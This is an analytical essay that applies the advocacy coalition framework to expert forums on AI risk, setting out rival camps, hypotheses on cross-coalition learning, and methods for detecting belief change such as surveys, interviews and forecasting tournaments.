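# Learning between rival coalitions in expert forums on AI risk

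## What coalitions and beliefs mean, and who disagrees about AI risk

The advocacy coalition framework is a political science theory about how people with opposed convictions compete to shape public policy, and how far evidence changes their minds. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created it in the 1980s, at first mostly for American energy and environmental policy. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because experts who disagree sharply about the dangers of AI now sit on the same panels and contribute to the same reports. Some fear that people will lose control of advanced systems. Others think this fear draws attention away from the discrimination and surveillance that AI already makes possible, and a third group doubts that a catastrophe is likely. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith hypothesized that opponents learn from each other mainly in prestigious forums that follow professional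 norms. Whether this has happened with AI depends on what counts as a coalition, a belief and a case of learning.

### The framework

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith developed the framework because they were dissatisfied with existing policy research, as Weible and Nohrstedt recount in *The advocacy coalition framework*. Scholars commonly described policymaking as a cycle of stages, which put events in order without explaining what caused them. Research on how governments carry out laws had split into top-down and bottom-up schools, and neither satisfied Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith. They also wanted a more realistic model of people than the rational actor of microeconomics, a time span of ten years or more, and a serious account of how scientific and technical information affects political conflict. The framework is meant for "wicked" problems, which Sabatier and Weible (2007), in *Theories of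 the Policy Process*, describe as involving substantial conflict over goals, important technical disputes and actors from several levels of government. AI policy fits that description well enough. By 2007 scholars had used the framework in at least 88 case studies, on subjects from water to drugs and domestic violence.

The basic unit is the policy subsystem, which consists of a topic, a territory and the people who regularly try to influence policy on that topic there. California water policy is the standard example. Members include legislators, officials, lobbyists, journalists and researchers, and Sabatier and Weible place researchers among the central players. In this theory, a scientist on an advisory panel or in another expert forum can therefore belong to a coalition, even if she appears neutral.

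Drawing the boundary of a subsystem takes some judgment. Sabatier and Weible advise looking at the institutions that structure interaction. Their example is car pollution in the United States, which researchers felt justified in treating separately from air pollution in general because it had its own title in the Clean Air Act, large dedicated units in the federal and Californian agencies, and a distinct research community. The boundary is harder to draw for international questions because treaties add a level of government with very little authority over the levels below.

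Within a subsystem, an advocacy coalition is a set of people from different organisations who share certain basic beliefs about the policy area and coordinate to a nontrivial degree. Coordination can be strong, as when allies carry out a common plan, or weak, as when they only watch what the others do and adjust. Sabatier and Weible expect two to five coalitions in a typical subsystem. The definition requires both shared beliefs and coordination, and critics have questioned the coordination. Edella Schlager objected in 1995 that the framework gave too little reason to think that people with similar beliefs work together. Weible later asked participants in a dispute over marine protected areas in California which organisations they sought to coordinate with, and the clusters matched the clusters of belief. That is one dispute in one state, and anyone who claims to have found a coalition elsewhere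 needs similar evidence.

### Three tiers of belief

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith arrange beliefs in a hierarchy, from the most general and stubborn to the narrowest and most pliable.

Deep core beliefs apply to nearly all policy areas. They include assumptions about human nature, about whether liberty or equality matters more, and about whose welfare should take priority. People form them largely in childhood and hardly ever give them up. Beliefs about how much weight future people deserve are one example. Someone who gives a person born three centuries from now as much weight as a neighbour has a strong reason to put preventing human extinction above most other aims, whichever technology poses the risk.

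Policy core beliefs apply such commitments to a whole subsystem. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith list eleven components, including whose welfare counts, how far to trust governments or markets, what role experts should play, and how serious the subsystem's problems are and what causes them. A clear example in AI policy is the belief that loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system) belongs at the centre of policy. A person's deep core beliefs do not settle which policy core beliefs they hold. Sabatier and Weible mention conservatives who generally prefer markets but accept a good deal of government intervention against water pollution. Similarly, a person who gives no special weight to future generations may still put loss of control first, for the sake of people now alive.

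Secondary beliefs concern only part of the subsystem, such as the detailed rules of one programme or the causes of a problem in one locality. One example is a belief about whether releasing a model's weights adds much to the risk of misuse. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and sufficient hardware can run and alter the model. One expert may think release is dangerous because nobody can recall the files afterwards, while another may think it adds little to what malicious people can already find. An experiment could change either expert's mind, for instance by comparing how far volunteers get on a risky task with an open model and with a search engine. Either expert could also change position on weights without changing a more basic view of whether loss of control is the main problem.

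A belief is secondary because it is narrow in scope, not because it is factual, though the two are easily confused. The overall seriousness of AI's dangers is partly a factual question, but beliefs about it belong to the policy core because so much of a person's outlook on AI depends on them. A narrow question can also become part of the core. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith place a policy preference there once it concerns the whole subsystem, is highly salient and has divided people for some time. If people came to recognise their allies by their views on open weights, we should expect them to defend those views much more stubbornly.

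Opponents can also agree most easily on beliefs in the lower tier. Around Lake Tahoe, participants divided over whether to develop land or preserve it, but Sabatier and Weible note that the two sides might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe. Such agreement is sometimes useful, but it doesn't resolve the dispute over development.

### The devil shift and learning

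The framework offers a psychological explanation for why people rarely change their minds. People filter information through their existing beliefs, so members of rival coalitions interpret the same evidence differently and come to distrust each other. They also feel losses more keenly than gains, and therefore remember defeats better than victories. Together these tendencies produce what Sabatier and his colleagues call the devil shift, in which people see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they probably are. The devil shift reinforces itself, because people who fear their opponents have reason to stay close to their allies and avoid the other side, and so have fewer chances to discover that their opponents are less frightening than they supposed. The bitter exchanges of 2023 between people worried about AI catastrophe and people worried about AI's present harms are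 an obvious place to look for this pattern.

Policy-oriented learning is the framework's term for a change that overcomes these obstacles. Weible and Nohrstedt quote the definition: "enduring alterations of thought or behavioral intentions" that come from experience and bear on a person's policy beliefs. The change has to last, so a concession in a meeting that the speaker forgets the next month does not count. It can concern means as well as ends, so finding out which arguments persuade legislators is also learning. The definition does not require opponents to move closer together. Much learning happens inside coalitions and strengthens existing beliefs, which is called belief reinforcement. Cross-coalition learning is narrower and occurs when people revise a belief through exchange with a rival coalition.

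Sabatier and Weible expect such learning to affect secondary beliefs and to take perhaps ten years or more. They think it exceedingly unlikely that members of a coalition will voluntarily change their policy core beliefs. When those beliefs do change, they first look for a shock that could explain it, such as a disaster, a recession or a change of government. This makes learning harder to identify in AI, where new systems appear every few months. An expert who becomes more worried between two panel meetings may have learned from the other panellists or may have watched the technology improve.

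### Three camps

The *catastrophic-risk camp* gives priority to severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. One member is Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on American AI policy and China, reports his warning that systems powerful enough to pose existential problems may arrive sooner than people think. The essay also gives an argument common in this camp, that companies unable to prevent accidents with today's systems will almost certainly fail to handle the graver problems of more powerful ones. People who accept this argument have a reason to care about present failures too, though mainly as signs of those future problems.

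The *AI ethics camp* gives priority to harms that are already occurring: discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. The linguist Emily Bender is a prominent member. In *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers*, a podcast episode on the 2023 hearings in the United States Congress, Bender and Hanna (2023) criticised an "alarmist fixation" on p(doom), a person's estimated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. They contrasted this fixation with the data privacy laws they considered overdue. Their complaint therefore concerns the agenda as much as the size of the risk, and better forecasts alone would probably not answer it.

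The *sceptics* think AI catastrophe is unlikely, or too speculative to steer policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed version of this view in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think this requires no drastic intervention. Their main reason is that a technology changes society only as fast as organisations adopt it. They note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. They expect the large effects to take decades, as electricity's did. They still want policy that builds resilience against catastrophic risks, but warn that measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do damage if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Narayanan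 and Kapoor say they are stating a worldview rather than defending a single proposition, which is close to what Sabatier means by a belief system.

### Other ways of drawing the lines

This three-way division is provisional. It sorts people by a policy core belief, what they see as the main problem with AI, and does not yet show who coordinates with whom. Researchers who have looked for coalitions or clusters in AI policy have divided the field differently.

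Müller-Perron (2025) and a co-author applied the framework to American AI policy under President Biden and found two coalitions divided over regulation. The "innovation regulationists" wanted as little regulation as possible, on broadly libertarian grounds, while the "ethical regulationists" wanted stricter controls. In this account the first group prevailed, which helps explain why there were still few binding rules. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, describe a similar contest between optimists and sceptics about AI regulation. Their sceptics doubt the value of regulation but may still think AI is dangerous.

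On this map the AI ethics camp has a different main opponent, those who put innovation first. Alondra Nelson, who helped shape the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights while serving in the White House, told senators that regulation often spurs innovation, directing the point at people in industry who claim that safety and social benefit must give way to innovation. The AI Now Institute, in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, disputes the idea that AI's present course is inevitable. Neither is arguing against people who fear losing control of AI. Wang (2024), in *Game changer*, mapped the congressional testimony and AI manifestos of 2023 and found several distinct "pro-tech" and "pro-rights" groups. The pro-rights groups' priorities included both human rights and safety.

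The coalitions also change with the topic. In *The United States, China, and strategic Technologies*, Sinkkonen and Haar applied the same framework to the same presidency but asked about China, and found three coalitions. One favoured continued engagement, another wanted to use strategic technologies as weapons in great-power competition, and the third, which dominated, favoured selective decoupling.

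Studies of individual opinion group experts differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The first might well include both Bender and an enthusiast for rapid deployment. Field also found that 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so a joint statement saying this would be weak evidence that anyone had changed their mind. *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations* (2026) contrasts precautionary actors, who keep worst cases in mind, with promotion-oriented ones, who focus on what is most likely to happen. It treats this contrast as a simplification, since real positions vary continuously and most people mix the two. If so, any boundary between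 camps will misclassify some people.

It is also unclear whether coalitions have had time to form in AI policy. Sabatier and Weible distinguish mature subsystems, in which participants have specialised for years, from nascent ones. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 American state legislators around the turn of 2022 and studied how AI bills had passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They conclude that AI then had no subsystem of its own and no settled coalitions, which made compromise between the parties easier. Compromise became harder as lobbying became better organised and disputes turned to stronger forms of regulation. For *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024) examined 6,421 statements from parliament, government consultations and newspapers in Germany. They found a fragmented debate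 in which most participants treated AI as a matter of innovation policy and comparatively few focused on civil rights.

What agreement in a forum shows depends on which coalitions are treated as rivals. Suppose that a researcher who fears loss of control and a scholar of algorithmic discrimination serve on the same panel, and each comes away persuaded by the other that independent audits of AI models work better than they had thought. If the three camps are the rivals, this is cross-coalition learning and supports the hypothesis about forums. If Müller-Perron's two coalitions are the rivals, both experts probably belonged to the side that wanted stricter controls, so they learned from an ally, which the theory treats as far easier. Researchers therefore have to decide which coalitions are rivals before looking at the results. Otherwise, they could choose whichever division made a forum look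 successful.

The three camps seem the better choice for disputes about risk, because the framework defines coalitions partly by their policy core beliefs, which include beliefs about how serious a problem is. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzes debates between opposing experts, gives some further support. In the dispute over existential risk that it examines, with the AI scientist Yann LeCun on one side, the speakers disagreed about what AI will do and whether people can keep it controllable, but not about which outcomes are desirable. Evidence could at least bear on a disagreement of this kind.

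Even once the rival coalitions have been identified, they may agree on a policy without either changing its beliefs or learning anything from the other. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, urged the communities concerned with the near-term and long-term effects of AI to seek "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. They suggested regulating military AI and protecting public discourse as possible areas of agreement. Because the field is young, some participants may also arrive at a forum with no firm view. If they form one there, they have learned something but have not revised a coalition's belief.

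## The hypotheses on learning between rival coalitions

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith thought that opponents seldom learn from each other, but their framework includes five hypotheses about when they do. Four concern circumstances that make cross-coalition learning more likely: the level of conflict, the kind of forum, the available data and the type of system in dispute. The fifth concerns people who stand between the coalitions. Sabatier and Weible word all five nearly the same way as Weible and Nohrstedt but number them differently, so this section refers to them by subject.

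### Moderate, informed conflict

According to the conflict hypothesis, learning across coalitions is most likely at "an intermediate level of informed conflict". For conflict to be at this level, each coalition must have the technical resources to take part in the debate. The dispute must also be between one coalition's secondary beliefs and the other's core beliefs, or between important secondary beliefs of both, but not between the core beliefs of both.

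Technical resources matter because a coalition without its own analysts cannot tell a sound study from a slanted one, so its safest response to unwelcome evidence is to distrust it. For example, a group that campaigns against discriminatory hiring software may have no access to the software, and so have to either trust the vendor's figures or reject them.

The other requirement ensures that at least one side can change its view without giving up a core belief. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for treating AI as a normal technology depends heavily on the claim that organisations adopt it slowly. Someone who fears loss of control can accept that hospitals and banks will adopt AI slowly, because that danger could arise inside a laboratory. She can learn from Narayanan and Kapoor with little change to her own position, since the speed of adoption is a secondary matter for her, even though it is close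 to the core of theirs. Either side would find it much harder to change its view on whether people can keep advanced AI under control at all.

Weible and Nohrstedt describe the relation between conflict and learning as an inverted quadratic, without writing out an equation. The simplest version is:

L = a + bC − cC²

Here L is the amount of cross-coalition learning, C is the level of conflict, a is the amount of learning when there is no conflict, and b and c are positive constants. As conflict grows, bC adds to learning at a steady rate, while cC² subtracts from it slowly at first and then faster. The slope, b − 2cC, is zero at C = b/(2c), where learning peaks, so the curve is an upside-down U.

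Bitter conflict prevents learning because people who feel under attack put their effort into defending their position and refuting their opponents' claims. Too little conflict also prevents it. Experts have limited time, and Weible and Nohrstedt expect opponents who feel no threat to give their attention to more pressing issues, which makes them unlikely to study a rival's arguments carefully.

The curve can be built from these two effects. Suppose that learning is the product of attention and openness. Attention rises in proportion to conflict, as kC, and openness falls steadily from 1 to 0 as conflict approaches a maximum M, as 1 − C/M. Then:

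L = kC(1 − C/M) = kC − (k/M)C²

This is the earlier equation with a = 0, b = k and c = k/M, and its peak is at M/2. That result depends on the assumption that both effects are linear. If openness collapsed at the first public insult, the peak would come much earlier. The hypothesis does not specify where the peak lies.

Researchers also cannot work out the level of conflict from the amount of learning, so they have to measure it separately. With k = 4 and M = 1, for example, learning is 0.36 whether conflict is 0.1 or 0.9. The members of a forum with little learning may therefore be indifferent to each other, or they may loathe each other.

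### What makes a forum professional

The forum hypothesis is that cross-coalition learning is most likely when there is a professionalized forum. Such a forum is "prestigious enough to force professionals from different coalitions to participate", and professional norms of evidence govern its discussions.

The devil shift gives people reasons to avoid their opponents, but a prestigious forum brings them together anyway because an invitation to it would be embarrassing to refuse. Once they meet, strong professional norms mean that a participant who ignores a good counterargument loses standing among her colleagues, including those on her own side. Weible and Nohrstedt add a third factor, common analytical training, which gives opponents a shared way to recognise a bad argument. For example, two epidemiologists who disagree about a drug will usually agree on what would make a trial of it worthless.

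The norms have to dominate because experts also answer to other people. In *Analytical debates and policy learning*, Jenkins-Smith (1988) used cases from federal energy policy to argue that analysts respond to the organisations they work in, which both admirers and critics of policy analysis tend to forget. A company's researcher on an AI panel answers to colleagues in her field and to an employer with products to sell. If she expects the employer to punish a concession, her training alone may not make her concede.

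A forum can easily have prestige without shared training, or the reverse. The World Economic Forum is prestigious, but the politicians, executives, scientists and celebrities who attend it have no common method for settling a technical dispute. A small workshop of specialists may have excellent norms, yet nobody's reputation suffers if they decline to come. The two conditions can also conflict. An AI panel made up only of machine-learning researchers would share a training but leave out many of the lawyers and social scientists who study discrimination and surveillance. Adding them would bring in more of the rival coalition but weaken the common standard of proof.

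Weible and Nohrstedt also distinguish open forums, which anyone may join, from closed forums, which restrict participation. The organiser of a closed forum can select people with similar training but could instead select for loyalty, so closing a forum doesn't guarantee professional norms.

A panel with a fixed membership may still meet in public, so closed participation is also different from secrecy. Fischer and Leifeld (2015), in *Policy forums*, review arguments for and against letting the public watch. Speakers under observation tend to treat opponents with more respect and take their arguments more seriously, but behind closed doors they can admit that a problem is complex, or change position, without losing face. Privacy may therefore make learning easier but harder for outsiders to detect.

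Sabatier and Weible give more detailed advice on design, combining the idea of professional forums with research on mediating disputes. They recommend a respected neutral chair who reminds scientists of professional norms, and funding from sources in different coalitions. They also advise including groups that others find difficult, as long as these groups represent many people. A forum probably needs at least half a dozen meetings over about a year. The same representatives should keep attending, because opponents come to trust each other as individuals and that trust is lost when representatives are replaced.

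Some of this advice is meant to produce agreements, which need not involve learning. Sabatier and Weible favour a consensus rule because a dissatisfied party can usually wreck a policy later, in court or elsewhere. Giving everyone a veto encourages people to look for wording that each side can tolerate. They also regard a "hurting stalemate", in which every party finds the status quo unacceptable, as the basic precondition of successful negotiation. Such a stalemate may follow decades of fighting, as it did at Lake Tahoe, where the coalitions eventually reached an agreement. Bitter opponents can thus settle under conditions where the conflict hypothesis predicts little learning.

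### Other reasons to attend

Learning plays a much smaller part in Fischer and Leifeld's account of forums. They define a policy forum as an organisation with clear boundaries in which diverse participants meet repeatedly to deal with policy issues, which excludes one-off conferences. People join when they expect to gain more than they give up to prepare and attend, including whatever else they could have done with the time.

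In this account participants exchange resources, and a forum is worthwhile when pairs of participants could not make the exchange on their own. A scientist might lend credibility to a government, the government might show a company its plans early, and the company might give the scientist access to its models. Each gives to one party and receives from another, so the exchange needs all three, but none of them has to change their mind about AI.

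Fischer and Leifeld list eight goals that bring people to forums: solving a policy problem, pressing their own position, legitimising a policy, gaining reputation, putting an issue on the agenda, moving a decision to a friendlier venue, reducing uncertainty and learning, and making contacts and building trust. Even the goal of learning covers more than cross-coalition learning, because it includes finding out what other participants want. An expert who discovers which wording her opponents would accept has learned something useful for the next negotiation, but her views on AI may not have changed.

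Under both accounts, rivals will attend a prestigious forum, but their behaviour afterwards should differ. If participants have learned, their views should stay changed after the forum ends and they have nothing more to gain from it. If they came for reputation or influence, they may sign a joint report and then return to their old positions. This second account offers a plausible alternative explanation for almost any joint statement, but it does not show that learning is rare, because Fischer and Leifeld built it from existing literature and left its application to particular cases to later research.

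### Accepted data and natural systems

The data hypothesis is that rival coalitions are more likely to learn from each other on problems with accepted quantitative data and theory than on problems where data and theory are mostly qualitative, quite subjective or missing. People filter information, and someone who dislikes a finding can usually find a fault in the sample or the measure. They have fewer ways to dismiss the finding if both coalitions accepted the measure before they saw the result.

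Weible and Nohrstedt call this property analytical tractability. It depends more on whether both coalitions accept the data and theory than on whether the data are numerical. A person's p(doom) is a number, but an expert who regards such estimates as guesswork has no reason to revise their own views when a colleague's figure rises from 5% to 20%. There is also a risk of circularity, because coalitions that accept the same data and theory already agree about a good deal. Researchers can avoid this by asking both sides, before anyone collects evidence, what evidence they would accept.

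The natural-systems hypothesis is that problems about natural systems are more conducive to learning than problems about purely social or political systems. Sabatier and Weible's reasons are that many of the critical variables in social systems are "active strategists" and that controlled experiments are more feasible in natural systems. Unlike soil eroding on a slope, a company may change its behaviour as soon as it learns what a regulator intends to measure, and a finding can stop being true because people reacted to it.

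AI falls on both sides of this division. Researchers can run one model thousands of times under the same conditions, which is closer to chemistry than to politics. But much of the danger depends on what companies, governments and criminals do with models, and these actors respond to each other and to the research. We should therefore expect opponents to learn from each other more easily about how a model behaves in a test than about how states will behave in a race to build AI.

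### Policy brokers

According to the broker hypothesis, technical information that accumulates without persuading the opposing coalition may still influence policy, at least for a time, if it changes the minds of policy brokers. Brokers are mainly concerned with keeping conflict within acceptable limits and finding a reasonable solution. They have less invested in either coalition's beliefs, so evidence that threatens an advocate may help a broker choose between options.

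A job title does not show whether someone is a broker. Weible and Nohrstedt treat this as an empirical question, since a civil servant may belong to a coalition and a lobbyist may act as a broker. They also report Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's suggestion that brokers may learn first and help the coalitions learn later.

If the broker hypothesis is right, a government may change its policy after an expert report even if none of the experts changed their views in the forum. But the policy change might not involve learning by anyone. Weible (2008), in *Expert-Based Information and Policy Subsystems*, distinguishes three uses of expert information. In the learning use, research gradually alters beliefs as it accumulates, and a single study rarely has much effect. In the instrumental use, findings directly shape a decision. In the political use, decision makers cite findings to legitimise decisions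 they have already made. To support the broker hypothesis, a researcher would have to rule out the political use by showing that the officials held a different view beforehand.

### Whether the hypotheses can fail

A hypothesis is of little use if its supporters can reconcile it with any result, and the term "intermediate" is vague enough to let them. A researcher who finds learning in a forum could conclude that conflict there must have been moderate, and one who finds none could conclude that it was too high or too low. Weible's classification of subsystems comes close to this circular reasoning. He describes collaborative subsystems as having cooperative coalitions and intermediate conflict, and says that their members' beliefs are compatible enough for them to cooperate. If cooperation helps define the category, we learn nothing new by finding that coalitions in it work well together.

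Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring conflict before the forum meets, using something other than cooperation or learning. They could count public attacks between the coalitions or ask members how much harm they would expect if the other side won. They would also need at least four forums, ranging from low to high conflict. The quadratic equation has three constants, so some parabola will always fit three forums with different levels of conflict exactly. Three forums could show that the curve bends in the opposite direction from the one predicted, but checking its shape requires at least a fourth.

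It is also unclear whether learning needs all the favourable conditions or only some. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith state the hypotheses separately and mostly in terms of what is "most likely" or "more conducive", which suggests that each condition helps by itself. They present only the two requirements within the conflict hypothesis as necessary. Weible's summary joins intermediate conflict, a professional forum, technical resources and attention to secondary beliefs with an "and", so it is easy to read all four as required together. In an excellent forum on a question with no accepted data, for example, some learning should still occur if each condition helps by itself, but none should if all are needed.

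AI policy has too few forums to separate these readings. The four conditions of conflict, forum, data and type of system give sixteen combinations, even if each is treated as either favourable or unfavourable. The conditions also tend to occur together, since a question with good data is easier to discuss professionally and less likely to become bitter. Comparing several questions within one forum avoids part of this problem, because the forum's prestige and chair stay the same while the data vary.

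A similar worry is that a defender of the framework could classify beliefs after the fact, calling those that experts revise secondary and those they keep policy core. Sabatier and Weible would answer that a belief's scope determines its category, and that researchers can establish scope in advance. They expect people to change their minds more readily about the causes of air pollution in Los Angeles than about its causes nationwide.

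This answer helps, but a belief's scope depends on how the subsystem is defined. A belief about open weights is secondary within AI policy as a whole, but it would belong to the core of a subsystem limited to the regulation of open models. A researcher who chose the subsystem after seeing the results could still make them fit the prediction.

Critics also complain more generally that the framework changes so often that it is a moving target. Sabatier and Weible reply that revising it every six years or so is a strength. They want to be "clear enough to be proven wrong", and when they are, they may revise the framework as long as its basic principles survive. They had already revised assumptions about interest groups that suited the United States better than Europe. The complaint hardly applies to the learning hypotheses, since Weible and Nohrstedt printed them in 2012 almost exactly as they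 stood in the 1999 version.

The wording has stayed stable, but researchers still can't tell from it how much conflict is intermediate or how much prestige is enough. Weible and Nohrstedt concede that learning needs more theoretical and practical work than any other part of the framework. They also report results that went against the framework, including a study of Danish pharmacy policy in which coalitions learned about policy core beliefs. So the hypotheses can be tested and found wrong, as long as researchers define their categories first.

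For an AI forum, this means choosing the rival camps, identifying the secondary beliefs, and measuring the conflict beforehand. Because the hypotheses concern likelihood, a single contrary case would weaken but not refute them. The broker hypothesis is the hardest to refute, since it requires only that information *can* affect policy in this way.

| Hypothesis | Prediction for an AI forum | Observation that would count against it |
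|---|---|---|
| Moderate, informed conflict | Members of rival camps revise more secondary beliefs where conflict was moderate beforehand, both camps had technical experts and the dispute did not set core against core. | Members revise as much or more in forums that began in indifference or open hostility, or where one camp had no technical experts. |
| Professionalized forum | Experts learn more from rivals where refusal to attend is costly and professional norms govern discussion than in venues that lack either feature. | Rival experts attend such a forum and change their views no more than similar experts who did not take part. |
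| Accepted data and theory | Within one forum, members revise their views more on questions where both camps accepted the data and theory in advance. | Members revise their views as much or more on questions where the camps dispute the data or have none. |
| Natural over social systems | Members learn more about matters open to controlled experiment, such as a model's behaviour in a test, than about how companies or states will react. | Members learn as much or more about the reactions of companies and states. |
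| Policy brokers | Officials or mediators change their views after receiving technical information, and policy follows, although the rival camps do not move. | Across several forums, brokers keep their earlier views as evidence accumulates, or policy changes only where a rival camp has changed its views first. |

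## How a change of belief in an expert forum can be detected

The hypotheses on learning concern when experts change their beliefs, so testing them requires a way to detect such a change. Researchers have to show that the expert held a certain belief before the forum met, that she held a different one afterwards, that the new belief lasted, and that something in the forum caused the change. For cross-coalition learning, that cause must be an exchange with a rival, not a talk with an ally or a paper she read on her own.

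The framework asks only for a "relatively enduring" change, in the definition that Moyson and Scholten (2018) quote in *Theories on policy learning*, so it is unclear how long a new belief must last. A change can partly fade within weeks. In the experiment in *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, participants read challenges to statements they agreed with. Their belief in non-political statements fell by 1.28 points immediately, but about 48 days later it was only 0.75 points below its starting level. Their belief in political statements fell much less, by 0.31 points immediately and 0.20 at the later measurement. A questionnaire at the end of a forum's last session would therefore probably overstate what members had learned.

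The cause of a change of belief is usually the hardest part to establish. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his probability estimates had shifted and that he now put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10%. The dated note is good evidence that his belief changed, but colleagues' arguments, new AI systems or further thought could each have caused the change.

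### Surveys before and after

The most direct method is to ask the same people the same questions before and after they meet. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of this kind from a Harvard event, where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction and Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him. About 180 people attended and 89 answered both surveys. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the ten respondents who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

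The event lasted about an hour, so outside news can hardly explain the rise. But Kestin and Soares report no later survey, and the new estimates may not have lasted a week. If a study waits a year to check for persistence, outside news could explain any change it finds, because much happens in AI in a year. For example, the release of ChatGPT, according to Field, significantly affected how research participants saw progress towards human-level intelligence.

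Respondents may also give the answer they think the organisers want. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, and he and Kestin acknowledge that an anonymous poll reduces this pressure but does not remove it. Their answer format would also suit a panel badly, because the lowest of its seven ranges was "under 5%". A sceptic who moved from 1% to 4% would have ticked the same box twice.

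### Interviews and memory

If nobody ran a survey beforehand, researchers can still ask participants what they used to think. For *Policy-Oriented Learning Among National Forest Stakeholders in the Pacific Northwest*, Lange (2016) interviewed 20 people about disputes that went back to the late 1980s. She recorded a belief change only when someone clearly described one, with phrases such as "I used to think". She recorded phrases such as "My beliefs are stronger than before" separately, as affirmation. She also asked what had changed people's minds, which researchers cannot learn by only repeating the same survey questions, although people may be wrong about their own reasons.

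People often misremember their earlier beliefs. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to eleven weeks later, the students read a text on the subject, gave their current view and tried to recall their first answer. Those who read a text against their original view moved from an average of 2.23 to 4.02 on a nine-point scale, where 1 was the most extreme form of that original view. They recalled having started at 3.58, so they remembered a change of 0.44 points, about a quarter of the actual 1.79. A second experiment found almost the same proportion.

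Wolfe and Williams also describe an older experiment that looks more like a forum. In 1973 Goethals and Reckman put high school students who agreed about school bussing into discussion groups, each with a planted member who argued the opposite. The students tended to move towards the planted member's position, and then misremembered their original attitudes as closer to their new ones.

Interviews may therefore miss much of the learning, but they could also overstate it. Wolfe and Williams cite a theory that people reconstruct a past attitude from their present one and an assumption about how much they have changed. Someone who thinks of a panel as a transforming experience might then exaggerate its effect.

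A year spent defending a joint report could also distort memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers secretly altered some of the participants' questionnaire answers. When participants did not notice an alteration, their later memory of the answer had shifted towards it 68% of the time. They also recalled 19% of their unaltered answers differently. A panel member who has often repeated a compromise might similarly come to remember it as her first opinion, though the experiment did not test this.

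Larger samples do not correct faulty memory. Pattison (2013), in *The Effect of Organizational Affiliation On Learning As Policy Belief Change*, surveyed 272 people involved in Colorado's climate and energy policy, but relied on their own reports of how their beliefs had changed. Lange's method has a further weakness. She assigned people to coalitions based on what they said about the problems of the late 1980s and early 1990s, so she could have put someone whose memory had drifted in the wrong coalition. She also warns that representatives may give their organisation's "sanctioned" beliefs and that veterans may avoid contradicting what they once said in public.

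### Texts and networks

Researchers can date a change of position without relying on anyone's memory by comparing successive editions of a report and recording the position each takes on a question such as open model weights. This measures what the group was prepared to publish. A new edition may differ because members changed their minds, because different people wrote it, or because one side gave way on open weights in return for a sentence elsewhere. Moyson, Scholten and Weible (2017), in *Policy learning and policy change*, point out that learning by individuals does not automatically become learning by the group, and that whether it does depends partly on the group's rules for exchanging information and making decisions. Under a consensus rule, for example, one member could keep a text unchanged after everyone else had changed their minds.

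Signed individual statements avoid that problem, but public positions may differ from private ones. *Are responses to official consultations and stakeholder surveys reliable guides* (Ingold, Varone and colleagues, 2020) compares what organisations and other participants in Swiss climate, energy and water policy told the government officially with what they wrote in a survey soon afterwards. They generally rated the policies more favourably in the survey, and those who had lost the political fight tended to raise their ratings most. Ingold and her co-authors suggest that the losers either gave socially desirable answers or had less stable positions than the advocacy coalition framework assumes. The survey differed from the consultation in form and date, so the comparison cannot show which explanation is right. Someone who lost an argument over an AI report might similarly speak well of it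 a month later.

Discourse network analysis extends the coding of texts to a whole debate. Researchers record who supported or rejected which claim, and link people who took the same position. If they draw the network for successive years, they can see whether links between the camps increase. But a link shows only that two people took the same position in public. If journalists stop asking about extinction and start asking about audits, on which the camps already agreed, links between the camps will increase even though nobody has changed their mind.

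Researchers can also build networks from surveys. Gronow, Satoh and Ylä-Anttila, in *The conditions for policy-oriented learning*, used a survey that asked organisations in Finnish climate policy, at two points in time, about their beliefs, whom they got scientific information from and whom they worked with. For each pair of organisations, they examine whether the two moved closer together or further apart in their beliefs. They also separate contact within a coalition from contact between coalitions, which earlier studies tended to mix. Organisations whose views are already converging may seek each other out, so in any such data contact can be a result of convergence as well as a cause.

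### Forecasts at each stage

A recorded probability can reveal smaller changes in belief than a five-point scale of agreement, and repeated forecasts can show when they occurred. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) to forecast long-run risks. Participants first forecast alone, then again after discussing the questions with others of their own type. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and participants discussed the questions and forecast again. Finally, they saw the forecasts and arguments of other groups and could update their own forecasts.

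This sequence separates learning within a camp from learning between camps, provided that the participant types match the rival camps. Experts and superforecasters may each include both worried and sceptical people, so researchers still have to sort participants by their beliefs.

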